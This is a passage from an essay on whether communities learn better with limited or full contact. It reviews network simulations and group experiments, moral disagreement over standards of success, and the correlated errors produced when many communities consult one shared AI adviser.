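Wu and O'Connor would rather use research funding, with most of the budget going to the most promising theories and a small, steady share to the rest, while everyone shares their results. A single gambler can do well the same way, by playing the slot machine that looks best most of the time and occasionally trying the others. Where experts disagree about what is promising, funders could hold a lottery among the proposals that pass a basic review.

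Planned exploration has difficulties too. Scientists choose their own topics, and businesses pay for 72 per cent of American research and development. People who work on unlikely theories risk their careers and may deserve compensation. Medical ethics forbids enrolling patients in a trial of a treatment that doctors already believe is inferior. Even so, planned exploration does not require anyone to be ignorant or biased.

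Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare the effects of density, community size, the strength of starting beliefs, adaptive ways of learning, and weak ties. They conclude that reducing contact is only one possible way to make a group more accurate. Gains in accuracy often take a great deal of resources, and they think anyone who applies such models should take this into account. Wu had also found earlier that people can preserve variety by copying any better solution, not just the best one, so a community need not hide its results to avoid converging too early.

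### Which moral and political questions are like this?

A moral or political question resembles the doctors' problem if communities can learn about a practice only by living with it, and would stop learning if they all gave it up. Many disputes are not like this. For example, people can keep arguing about whether animals have rights however farms treat them. Like the people drawing marbles, they may still mislead one another by repeating opinions, but sharing their reasons would help more than staying apart.

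Political institutions are a closer match, because there are few countries or states to try them in and the results are hard to interpret. The towns considering a four-day school week might be in this position. Test scores vary from year to year for many reasons, and the effect of a shorter week is probably small. If the other seventeen towns hear that the first three had a bad year, they may all decide not to try the shorter week. Smallpox vaccination, by contrast, worked so well that keeping towns from hearing about it would only have led to more deaths.

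Utopian communities also had few trials and noisy results, yet the famous failure of New Harmony did not end the experiments. Followers of Owen founded Ralahine four years after it collapsed. Their firm belief kept the experiments going, as limited contact does in Zollman's model.

Time is a serious problem for the political version of the argument. Groups in the simulations may need hundreds of rounds to reach the truth, but a school reform that takes four years to show results allows only twenty-five rounds in a century. Over that period, limited contact between communities might keep a practice alive somewhere without producing enough evidence to persuade anyone else.

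The argument can also apply where much is at stake. The effect is strongest when the options are nearly equal, but scarce evidence can hide a large difference as well. Suppose one kind of constitution carries a yearly civil war risk of 1 per cent and another kind 2 per cent, and ten countries live under each for ten years. About four times in ten, the countries with the safer constitution will have had at least as many civil wars as the others. If every country then copied the more dangerous constitution, the harm could be terrible and might last for generations. This is a much better case for limited contact than the school week, partly because nearly everyone counts a civil war as a failure, while people agree much less about what makes a good school or a good marriage.

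## Experiments on human groups with more and less contact

The scientists in these simulations follow the modeller's rules, but real people may not. Psychologists and sociologists have therefore put volunteers into small networks, set them a problem, and controlled whose answers each of them could see. Volunteers are assigned to networks at random, so a consistent difference between networks almost certainly comes from the difference in contact. Researchers have mostly used landscapes, where a player usually learns exactly how good an answer is by trying it, so they have mainly tested whether contact leaves groups stuck on second-rate answers. They have done much less to test whether a run of bad luck makes people give up a good answer, as Zollman's doctors did.

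### Guessing numbers and looking for oil

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers between 0 and 100 for 15 rounds. Each number had a hidden score, and after every round the players saw their own score along with their neighbours' guesses and scores. In one experiment, two numbers were equally good, yet members of a group still tended to settle on the same one, evidently because they were copying one another.

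The best network depended on the problem. In an early report on the game, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2005) found that when a problem had only one peak, groups were fastest if everyone saw everything. On harder problems, groups did better in a "small world", where most links are local and a few reach across the network. Goldstone explained in a Newswise release that different cliques could work on different answers while the long links spread the promising ones.

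In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 experiments over the web in which groups of 16 people searched for oil on a map with many local peaks. They compared eight networks, in all of which each person had three neighbours. In fast networks, usually called efficient, a discovery could reach everybody in a few steps. In slow networks, usually called inefficient, it had to pass through many people. People who shared information did better on average than people who searched alone, and people in fast networks did better than people in slow ones, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a landscape that was supposed to favour slow networks.

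Other researchers sometimes cite this study as showing the opposite of what it found. Zollman lists it among experiments in which limiting information helped. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), lists it as evidence that slow networks suit complex problems. The mistake is easy to make because Winter Mason also led the 2008 study, and the abstract of the 2012 paper describes earlier findings in favour of slow networks before it gives its own. The study is also limited as evidence for more contact. Everyone had three neighbours, so Mason and Watts did not test what happens when each person sees more of the others' results.

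### Whom people copy

Part of the disagreement may come from how people copy. In a 2007 simulation that inspired several of these experiments, David Lazer and Allan Friedman had agents on a rugged landscape copy their best-performing contact, or try a small change if no contact was doing better. Networks that spread information quickly led at first, but slower ones finished higher. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) repeated the comparison with a hundred agents and ten networks, and also tested a different copying rule.

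In one version of the model, each agent considered the best solution among three contacts. In the other, each considered the most common one. Agents adopted that solution only if it beat their own, and otherwise tried a small change to their own. When agents copied the best solution, slow networks did better than fast ones, as Lazer and Friedman had found. Fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution, and every network performed better under this rule than under the first. A new solution can't spread quickly under this rule until a few agents have adopted it. Meanwhile the others keep experimenting, and a fast network helps spread the good solutions they find.

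This may explain the result of the oil experiment, because players were disproportionately likely to copy an answer that two or three of their neighbours already shared. Barkoczi and Galesic admit they don't know exactly what rules those players followed.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran an experiment with people that was similar to Lazer and Friedman's simulation. They recruited 180 data scientists for eight contests, each between two groups, usually of ten. One group was fully connected. In the other, people formed a ring and saw only the two nearest people on each side. Over 15 rounds, the groups chose variables for a statistical model. In one contest, they predicted a company's weekly sales using some of 14 variables, which allows 16,384 models.

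After the first round, the average model was 69 per cent better in the fully connected groups than in the rings, because most of their members had immediately copied the best one available. By the end, the ring had found the better model in all eight contests, by 20 per cent on average. If the network made no difference, the same kind of group would win all eight less than 1 per cent of the time. Four of the rings found the best possible model, but none of the fully connected groups did. People in both kinds of group chose to explore equally often, but those in the rings explored from different places, so they discovered 36 per cent more models.

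Two features of the design may have made the fully connected groups look worse. The software let people move only to better solutions and, unless they copied, change only one variable at a time, so a group that had converged on one solution had little chance of finding a better one. Brackbill and Centola wanted to imitate workplaces that demand constant improvement, and letting agents sometimes move to worse solutions made little difference in their simulations.

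To give everyone the same amount to read, Brackbill and Centola showed members of the fully connected groups only the four best models among all their contacts. These members therefore all saw nearly the same short list, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage came from wide contact and how much from the shared list.

### Inventions that combine two lines of work

Sometimes a group has to pursue two lines of work separately and then join them. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) gives the example of the bench vise, which combines a screw with a lever. In the paper's experiment, 144 students in Montpellier mixed ingredients three at a time to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. Certain mixtures unlocked better ingredients along one of two paths. After three steps on a path, a player could go further only by combining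 ingredients from both.

In twelve groups of six students, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures throughout. In another twelve groups, the students worked in pairs for the first 36 of 72 trials, and then individuals took turns visiting other pairs for three trials each. The fully connected groups led early on, but on average they stopped finding better remedies after 35 trials. Six of them completed path A and four completed path B, but none completed both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups completed both paths and then combined them.

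Keeping pairs separate did not guarantee that they would take different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine. If each pair is equally likely to take either path, this should happen a quarter of the time, which matches the three groups out of twelve where it did. With six pairs, it would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. A few separate communities may therefore not be enough, unless something other than chance makes them differ.

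Derex and Boyd also suggest why their result differs from that of Mason and Watts. On the oil map, a player could drill anywhere, so a single lucky jump could take a stuck group to a higher peak. In the remedy game, players had to complete the earlier steps to reach the best mixtures, and a player far along one path lost points by starting again on the other.

Separation had few drawbacks in the game, because nobody forgot a recipe and copying one took no skill. Derex and Boyd warn that small isolated groups outside the laboratory lose skills and invent more slowly, so they expect an intermediate level of contact to work best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reaches the same conclusion about cultural accumulation. No pair in the 2016 experiment stayed alone for all 72 trials, so the results support a period of separation followed by contact but don't show that permanent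 separation would help.

### Contact now and then

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) included people who never had any contact. Volunteers in groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. They made 17 attempts at each map, each lasting at most 50 seconds, and a group succeeded if any member found the shortest route. In some trials, the computer also saved each person's best route and offered to reload it.

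| When members saw one another's routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when the computer saved best routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Without saved routes, groups with occasional contact succeeded significantly more often than groups with constant contact, after controlling for map difficulty and similar differences. They also succeeded more often than people with no contact, but that difference could have been due to chance. On average, groups with occasional contact had routes as good as those of groups with constant contact. People with no contact had clearly worse routes on average, because those who were doing badly had nobody to learn from.

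After a period of working apart, even the person with the best route improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' routes, although all of those were worse. A worse route can contain a good stretch that the best one lacks, and the others were more likely to have found such a stretch if they had been working separately.

This advantage disappeared when the computer saved people's best routes. People then tried 20 to 30 per cent fewer routes, and the three kinds of group succeeded about equally often. Time apart seems to help only if people use it to try something new, so a community that just repeats what it already does well may have little to offer its neighbours when they meet again.

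These experiments give little support to isolation. People who searched for oil alone did worse on average. In the route experiment, the best routes found by groups with no contact were better than those found by groups with constant contact, but not measurably better than those found by groups with occasional contact, whose members also did better on average. A simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) supports isolation more, since groups whose members only copied one another often did worse than if everyone had worked independently. But the simulated agents could also collaborate, combining their different skills to find solutions they could not otherwise have found. When they mainly collaborated, highly connected networks did best. On this account, a community should worry about how much it copies from its neighbours, but may still gain a lot from working with them.

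Paul Smaldino and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024) that many arrangements that help groups, such as sparse networks, stubborn habits and garbled messages, work by preserving transient diversity, though they also slow the group down. The exceptions are mostly problems that people can solve by simple trial and error, or groups whose members have conflicting incentives.

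The oil experiment fits this principle better than it first appears to. People in the fast networks explored more than people in the slow ones, so speed did not reduce their variety. Still, the principle is hard to test if researchers look for diversity only after they know which group won.

### When people share opinions

A group that shares scores can see which of its answers is best. When people share only opinions, the effect of contact depends heavily on who has influence. Zollman reports that laboratory players of the marble game waste much of their group's information, as the theory predicts. But sometimes a player trusts her own draw over what she has heard, and everyone after her learns something from her choice.

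In other experiments, people estimate a quantity and then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), contact reliably improves the average estimate when everyone has equal influence. If a few people have more influence, the average improves only when they pull it towards the truth. Influence tends to be unequal in ordinary conversation, even when everyone can speak to everyone, because talkative and persuasive people sway the group more.

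A well-connected centre can also help a group. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* describes an experiment in which 1,620 people had to solve a mystery whose early clues pointed to the wrong answer. Groups with a central core were better at changing their minds, but only if information flowed into the core as well as out of it.

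These experiments differ in several ways from a community arguing about how to live. Derex and Boyd's students played for about 36 minutes and could not talk to one another. Nobody in the route experiment disputed what made one route better than another, whereas people do dispute what makes one school better than another. Most of the players were strangers paid to do well, so they had no reason to reject a good answer because of who had found it. Members of rival churches or parties often do, so they may see everything the other side does and still learn as little as if they had no contact.

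### Teams and sciences outside the laboratory

Studies of working teams give mixed results. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams with 3 to 15 members, in which teams with denser ties performed modestly better. Other studies found that teams performed best at moderate density, or that density made no difference. Nobody assigned these teams their ties at random, and a team that is doing well may get along better and talk more.

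In a 2015 field experiment, Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani had programmers compete to solve a computational biology problem that biologists wanted solved. When contestants disclosed their solutions during the contest, others built on them efficiently, but the group tried a narrower range of approaches. The trade-off was much the same as in laboratory experiments. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that contact in this contest may have been closer to intermittent than constant, which could explain why disclosure helped.

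The best evidence from science itself comes from *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), in which Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans checked 51,292 published claims about how a drug or other chemical affects a gene against a large programme of automated experiments. Claims made in only one paper held up 19 per cent more often than expected by chance, and claims made in several papers held up 45.5 per cent more often. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 22 to 74 per cent.

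Danchev and colleagues then looked at the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Some came from centralized communities, where the same authors appeared on many papers and the teams used similar methods. These claims held up less often than claims from decentralized communities, which had more independent teams and more varied methods.

This study compares existing communities, so something else could explain part of the difference. For instance, tightly knit groups of researchers may form around subjects where the truth is harder to establish. The automated experiments are also an imperfect test, since a claim that is true of one type of cell can fail in another. But they check thousands of claims in the same way, and they don't depend on the opinions of the scientists who made those claims. The study is therefore much stronger evidence than a single case such as the history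 of ulcers.

The study by Danchev and colleagues is evidence for separate sources and varied methods more than for limited contact. Danchev and colleagues favour decentralized *collaboration*, and the teams in a decentralized field can still read and criticize one another's papers. These teams probably have an advantage because they make fewer correlated errors than teams that share members and methods.

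## Communities that judge success by different standards

Danchev and colleagues could check thousands of claims about drugs because researchers agree on what it means for a drug to affect a gene. The main models of independent inquiry assume the same kind of agreement. Kitcher's researchers all recognize a correct answer, Hong and Page's solvers all assign the same value to any given solution, and Zollman's doctors never disagree about whether a patient has recovered. In each case people share a *standard of success*, the measure a community uses to judge one answer better than another, so enough results would end their disagreement.

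Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, observe that formal models of science generally assume that scientists all judge success by the same standard, although scientists often don't. Some climate modellers want to predict global averages and others want to simulate one region, so they can reasonably rank the same models differently. Disagreement over standards is far more common in morals and politics.

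### Why results may not settle a moral question

Suppose a town has tried the four-day school week for five years. Test scores have slipped a little, fewer teachers have resigned, and parents of young children pay more for childcare. Everyone in town could accept these facts and still disagree about whether the trial succeeded. Many parents most want to know what kind of adults their children will become, and by the time they find out, the school will have changed again. The trial may also change how people judge it, since people who have lived with a practice for twenty years have often learned their standards from it. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the practice was a good idea.

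Some questions produce no feedback. Two countries could have opposite abortion laws for centuries without either seeing anything it would accept as proof that its law was wrong.

In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) argues that agreeing on values would not be enough to settle such disputes. He divides a moral perspective into six parts: a person's standards, her way of revising them, the categories she sorts the world into, the options she considers, her predictions about where each option would lead, and her way of combining all this into a ranking. Many opponents of abortion believe that an embryo has a soul, while many supporters of abortion rights have no such category. Even if both sides accepted the same moral principles, they would apply them to different things. Predictions can differ for similar reasons. Someone who sees an economic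 problem as a matter of exchange will tend to use economic models, while someone who sees it as a matter of domination may prefer sociological ones.

If each of the six parts had ten reasonable positions, and every combination were reasonable, there would be a million reasonable perspectives. People with identical standards could still hold any of 100,000. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because people's values, categories and predictions tend to go together.

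### One set of options, many landscapes

Michelini and Osorio built a landscape model in which scientists choose from the same approaches but score them differently. The standard setting has thirty scientists, and each approach consists of ten yes-or-no choices. A scientist gives each choice a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on that choice and on five of the others. The approach's value to her is the average of the ten scores.

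The diversity setting, *d*, is the probability that a score is controversial. If a score is controversial, the program draws between two and five rival scores and gives each scientist one of them at random. Otherwise, it draws one random score and gives it to everybody. At *d* = 0, everyone has the same standards. At *d* = 0.3, on average three of the ten scores that make up an approach's value are controversial.

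In each step, a scientist changes one choice and keeps the change if she thinks it is an improvement. She then adopts the best approach her contacts have shared, judged by her own standards, if it is better than her current one. Michelini and Osorio compared a ring with a complete network. They also compared scientists who shared only their current approach with scientists who also shared the one they had just tried, even if they had rejected it. They ran each combination of settings 500 times, for 150 steps each time, and measured success as the average value that scientists gave to their own final approaches.

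The program draws controversial and uncontroversial scores from the same range, so a scientist's own landscape is, on average, no easier in a diverse community than in a uniform one. Letting each scientist judge success by her own standards therefore doesn't in itself make this measure favour diverse communities.

In uniform communities, Michelini and Osorio found the familiar benefit of less contact. The ring network was slower than the complete network but more successful in the end. Sharing rejected approaches made almost no difference, because an approach one scientist rejected was rarely useful to anyone else.

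Diverse communities, by contrast, did best in a complete network, where everyone shared everything they tried, and there they could do much better than any uniform community. In the standard setting, they overtook a uniform community on a ring once *d* reached about 0.3. This threshold depended on how many versions a controversial score could have. At *d* = 0.3, the uniform ring still did better if there were only two versions, but the diverse community did better if there could be up to ten. Uniform communities also led for roughly the first 30 or 40 steps, because they agreed on a good approach sooner.

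Two towns that are redesigning their schools can show why rejected approaches matter. Each can adopt a four-day week (W), mixed-age classes (A) and farm work (F), in any combination. The first town cares most about test scores, and the second wants young people to stay in the valley. Their scores for the eight combinations are:

| | None | W | A | F | W+A | W+F | A+F | W+A+F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
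| First town | 40 | 30 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Second town | 40 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 90 |

The second town starts with none of the three changes, adopts the four-day week, and gets stuck at 50, because adding either mixed ages or farm work alone would make things worse. The first town starts with mixed ages and farm work. It tries adding the four-day week, dislikes the result, then drops farm work instead and settles at 60. If it reports only the arrangement it kept, the second town learns nothing useful. If it also reports the abandoned trial, the second town can move from 50 to 90. Michelini and Osorio call this "proxy serendipity", a lucky find made on someone else's behalf.

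The example also shows why a ring works badly for diverse communities. Suppose the two towns communicate only through a third, which has no use for the full combination either. The third town hears about the trial but doesn't adopt the combination, so it never passes the news on. In a uniform community, the middle town would value any result the other towns valued, so it would adopt the result and pass it on.

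These results reverse the advice to limit contact, but they are consistent with Zollman's reasoning. People with different standards keep exploring different things however much they talk, so they don't need separation to stay diverse.

Something similar has happened in real science. Justus von Liebig proposed a model of photosynthesis in 1843 because he wanted better harvests, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 because he was interested in formaldehyde. Scientists with quite different aims later reused parts of earlier models in their own.

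However, the model makes this kind of borrowing too easy. Its scientists always understand one another, communicate without effort, and know at once how well a new approach meets their standards. People who read about another town's way of life have to guess how well they would like it. The scientists also report every failure, while real people have little reason to publicize theirs. Michelini and Osorio suggest rewarding scientists for what they contribute to other people's successes. Mill's central office could help by requiring towns to record the trials they abandoned as well as those they kept.

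### Gaus's dilemma and Muldoon's answer

Gaus had already asked what happens to the Hong–Page argument when people disagree about value. His book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) applies the argument to communities that each have their own idea of a perfectly just society. In an essay on the book, Gaus (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a society that must organize public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible societies.

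A market socialist wants the market to supply private goods and voters to decide the rest. She gives her present society, where a bureaucracy supplies public goods and the market does everything else, a score of 50 out of 100. Putting public goods to a vote would bring society closer to her ideal, but it might lower the score to 40 because the rich would sway the vote. Having a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60, but it would move society further from her ideal. She must choose between a better society now and a step towards the best one, and she can't be sure how well the best one would work because it is so unlike any society she knows.

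Gaus's "Fundamental Diversity Insight" is that any one perspective tends to get stuck, and others can reveal better options close at hand. For example, someone who regards bureaucratic control of incomes as a stage on the way to democratic control may be able to help a person who is stuck, because in his view the move that raises the score is also a step towards the ideal.

Gaus also describes a "Fundamental Diversity Dilemma", in which a radically different perspective may have the most to offer, but its discoveries are also the hardest to recognize as discoveries. Hong and Page separate how people search from what they value. Gaus thinks this is unrealistic for most moral and political questions, because people who categorize the world differently will often value the same option differently too, and may even disagree about whether it is a perfect solution or a grave injustice.

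Gaus hopes that chains of contact will reduce the problem. In his example, a radical atheist and an evangelical Christian regard each other as mad or wicked. But the evangelical will listen to a Roman Catholic scientist, who will listen to a broad-minded secular scientist, who will listen to the atheist. Each end of the chain may learn something from the other. Michelini and Osorio's ring suggests that this is optimistic, because an idea can stop at the first intermediary who has no use for it, so the chain works only if the people in the middle pass on ideas they don't accept.

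Gaus rejects the proposal that people should sort themselves into like-minded moral communities. Members could live by rules they believe in, but they would lose contact with the people most likely to show them where they were wrong. He prefers overlapping networks, in which people follow different rules on some matters and share rules on others. For example, students in the 1960s could adopt new rules about sex among themselves while still living under everyone else's rules about property. Such a group needs some protection from outsiders who want to impose their own rules on it, but it doesn't need to be cut off from them.

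In Scott's symposium on Ryan Muldoon's 2016 book, *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Gaus raised the problem of recognition. Muldoon wants societies to learn from what Mill called experiments in living, and Gaus objected that one group's discovery will often be worthless to another. Muldoon replied that this happens only when people report a single overall value. If they report the separate features behind it, others can weigh those features for themselves. For example, if a town reports how its four-day school week changed test scores, resignations and childcare costs, rather than just that it "failed", a neighbour that is losing its teachers can reach a different verdict from the same trial.

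This is a good answer for schools, but it is less convincing where people disagree about which features exist. It resembles how Michelini and Osorio's scientists share approaches they have rejected. A town that doesn't believe in blasphemy, for example, won't record whether the new timetable led to any. Muldoon concedes that Gaus is right if communities have no features in common and can't reinterpret one another's.

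### Sharing predictions and sharing verdicts

Detailed reports can help communities use one another's work without bringing them closer to agreement. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) shows how this can happen even among simulated agents who all judge a theory's success by how well it predicts observations. The agents compare two theories of combustion, phlogiston and oxygen. Each agent keeps a set of predictions for each theory and a separate record of how strongly the evidence supports that theory, and can share the predictions, the record, or both.

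In one simulation, burning makes a substance take up gas and gain mass. Eight agents observe only the gas and eight observe only the mass. The phlogiston theory starts out predicting a loss of mass, so the mass observers' evidence counts heavily against it. The phlogiston and oxygen theories start out predicting the same average uptake of gas, so the gas observers see no evidence that counts as heavily against phlogiston. When the groups shared only their predictions, the mass observers came to favour oxygen and the gas observers came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared their support for each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

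In another simulation, twenty-four agents first saw evidence for phlogiston, and then the evidence changed. Four agents could see the change clearly, while the other twenty received only faint signs of it. When agents shared their support for the theories, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. Compared with no communication, sharing only predictions made the twenty slightly better at predicting but even slower to move towards the oxygen theory. Hallgren and colleagues write that agents can know what a theory predicts without knowing whether to adopt it.

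Hallgren's agents share a number that reflects how much evidence they have accumulated, while players in the marble game could announce only a colour. This difference may explain why the agents did well without sharing their raw observations, while the players went wrong by announcing verdicts instead of showing their marbles. The simulations did not test sharing raw observations, which might have worked as well or better. The agents also benefited because the best-informed among them were right. If a confident group had seen misleading evidence, sharing its level of support would presumably have spread the wrong theory in the same way.

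The best information for communities to share depends on what they want from one another. Communities with different aims can each take what they can use from detailed results, but communities trying to settle which theory is true also need to know how strongly the evidence has led others to favour each theory. Hallgren and colleagues warn that a language model that summarized theories' predictions without tracking which theory the evidence favours would provide only the first kind of information.

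### What a better answer could be

Philosophers disagree about what makes one moral answer better than another. Whether communities with different standards can find better answers at all depends on the view one takes, and so does the case for keeping those communities independent.

If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, then there is one correct landscape, and communities with the wrong standards are misreading it. Michelini and Osorio tested a version of this by choosing one scientist at random and treating her scores as correct. Diverse communities then never did better than uniform ones, and they did worse the more their standards diverged. Diverse communities still did better when they shared everything on a complete network than when they shared little on a ring.

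This test weakens the case for diversity less than it seems to. The uniform community always has the correct standard, because every member's scores match those of the scientist chosen. In reality, a whole society can share a wrong standard, as many did about slavery, and a few communities that judge differently offer some protection against that. But this helps only if people can eventually tell who was right, and nobody in the model can revise her standards.

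Belief in moral truth therefore supports the arguments of Kitcher, Hong and Page, and Zollman only where practice gives some sign of what that truth is. Mill thought it did, and expected that once workers had tried running their own co-operatives, only the least intelligent and energetic would go on working for wages. Most workers still work for wages, but a follower of Mill can reply that co-operatives have lacked capital and have never been fairly tested.

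When practical results don't show which community is right, agreement between communities may be among the best evidence available. Muldoon proposes that we should trust a moral principle more when more perspectives support it. Gaus replies that some Christians would reject this test because they believe only one path leads to the truth. He adds that people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe, and that intellectuals do this professionally, so one intuition can end up supported by dozens of arguments. This is a strong objection to counting arguments, and it also shows why separate sources matter, because a hundred arguments that all began with one intuition are hardly better evidence than the intuition alone.

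On another view, the better answer for a community is the one its members would accept after informed reflection, starting from their own values. Michelini and Osorio's main measure comes closer to this, although it measures satisfaction with an answer rather than endorsement on reflection. On this view, the case for limiting contact is weak between communities with different values, but it may still hold among communities that share them. Communities can still usefully pass unfinished work to one another when the recipient can improve it by its own standards. Kitcher's model needs several prizes rather than one, since no single discovery would satisfy everybody.

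On this view, the main danger is that contact between communities will change their values, which the model holds fixed. A small sect might adopt its neighbours' standards because its members are tired of being laughed at. Even if they then said they were satisfied, that would not show that they had found what they would have accepted on reflection. This is a reason to protect communities from pressure to conform, which was Mill's main worry, but not a reason to keep other people's results from them. The view also leaves open whose reflection counts when members of a community disagree.

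People might instead stop seeking the right answer together and look only for terms on which they can live in peace. Scott's introduction to the symposium describes a dispute over Devils Tower in Wyoming between Lakota people who hold rituals there and climbers. On Muldoon's approach, neither side has to convince the other about whether the place is sacred. The Lakota might give up some other public benefit if the climbers agree to stay away during important rituals. Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* similarly argues that a politically and epistemically fair process can make a democratic decision legitimate, without any separate standard for a good outcome.

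If coexistence is the only aim, most of the argument that separate communities find better answers no longer applies, because there is no shared solution to find. The communities still have to search for acceptable terms, but this requires contact, since each has to learn what the others would accept. A society may have good reason to let communities govern themselves, but the reason will be fairness or peace. For example, Gaus thinks more local control might reduce the hostility over abortion, but he doesn't claim it would reveal who is right. Zollman's argument could still apply to the narrower question of which constitutions best prevent civil war.

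## How a shared AI adviser makes errors and opinions alike

Communities with very different values still need many of the same facts. Towns that disagree about what schools are for may all want to know whether a four-day week lowers test scores, and they may all ask the same chatbot. How much this harms them depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how closely they follow its answers.

### Condorcet's theorem and eleven communities

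In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about votes on questions with one right answer and one wrong one. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, so that, given the true answer, learning that one voter got it wrong gives no clue about whether another did. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.78 in a group of three, 0.92 in a group of eleven, and more than 0.9999 in a group of 101.

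Suppose eleven communities face such a question, and each would be right with probability 0.7 if it decided alone. They can also ask an AI adviser that is right with probability 0.8. If all eleven copy the adviser, each community becomes more accurate, but they are all right or wrong together, so the majority's accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.80.

Copying the adviser only half the time avoids little of this loss. Suppose each community tosses a coin to decide whether to copy the adviser or work out the answer itself. When the adviser is right, each community is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the majority is right with probability of about 0.997. When the adviser is wrong, each community is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the majority is right with probability of about 0.149. Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.997 + 0.2 × 0.149, or about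 0.83.

| | Each community is right | The majority is right | No community is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decide alone | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.000002 |
| Each copies a 0.8 adviser half the time | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| All copy a 0.8 adviser | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Each copies a 0.95 adviser half the time | 0.825 | 0.955 | 0.0004 |
| All copy a 0.95 adviser | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An adviser that is right with probability 0.95 beats the independent majority, so a good enough adviser can make up for lost independence.

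Communities seldom vote together, and if each lives by its own answer, the first column matters most and copying the adviser is an improvement. The majority's accuracy matters when somebody else, such as a national government or an undecided town, goes by what most communities have concluded. The last column matters when people can recognize a right answer by its results, because one community that has it can then teach the others. By that measure, copying even the 0.95 adviser makes things worse, since on one question in twenty it leaves nobody with the right answer. Copying half the time keeps most of the protection against this, but only if the communities don't all turn to the adviser on the same questions.

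Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and eleven communities all chose the same one. If each community judged independently and had a 70% chance of being right, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹¹, or about 11,000 to 1. If they all copied an adviser with an 80% chance of being right, the odds are 4 to 1.

### Counting independent voices

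Statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of many voices. If n voices have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voices. The formula comes from asking how much averaging reduces error. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If the estimates are correlated, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is what a smaller number of independent estimates would give. Twenty voices with r = 0.3 count as about 3. Adding more voices hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3.

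If the adviser is right with probability 0.8 and the eleven communities copy it half the time, the correlation r between their answers is 0.21, and they count as about 3.5 independent communities. Three independent communities, each right with probability 0.75, would have a correct majority with probability 0.84. This is close to the 0.83 in the table, so the formula estimates the loss fairly well.

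Some correlation is harmless in a large society. In 2017 the economist Marcus Pivato proved that large groups can find the right answer if the average correlation between voters falls towards zero as the group grows. This could happen if people mainly influence their neighbours, since most pairs of people in a large society never meet. But an adviser that everyone consults links every pair, however large the society is.

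Correlated opinions can be a sign of good deliberation. *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) notes that most models based on Condorcet's theorem assume independent opinions, although people who deliberate together influence one another. If everyone honestly shared all their evidence and understood what they heard, they would end up agreeing, and their decision would be as reliable as their combined evidence allowed.

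In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, the philosopher Jack Wright (2024) makes a related objection to Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is more reliable when experts are more independent. Experts who influence one another agree more often. Dellsén's proof assumes that they are no more likely than other experts to agree on a true claim, so all their extra agreement must be on false ones. Wright sees no reason to assume this. He thinks independence is valuable because it brings more critical viewpoints to bear on a claim, and he compares ten identical experts deciding separately to checking the same evidence ten times. By this reasoning, a town keeps much of the benefit of independence if it asks a chatbot for its reasons and tests them against what its own people know, but not if it just accepts the verdict.

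### Do rival systems make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement above 33 per cent is to be expected, because people and models alike choose some wrong answers more often than others. More worryingly, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies.

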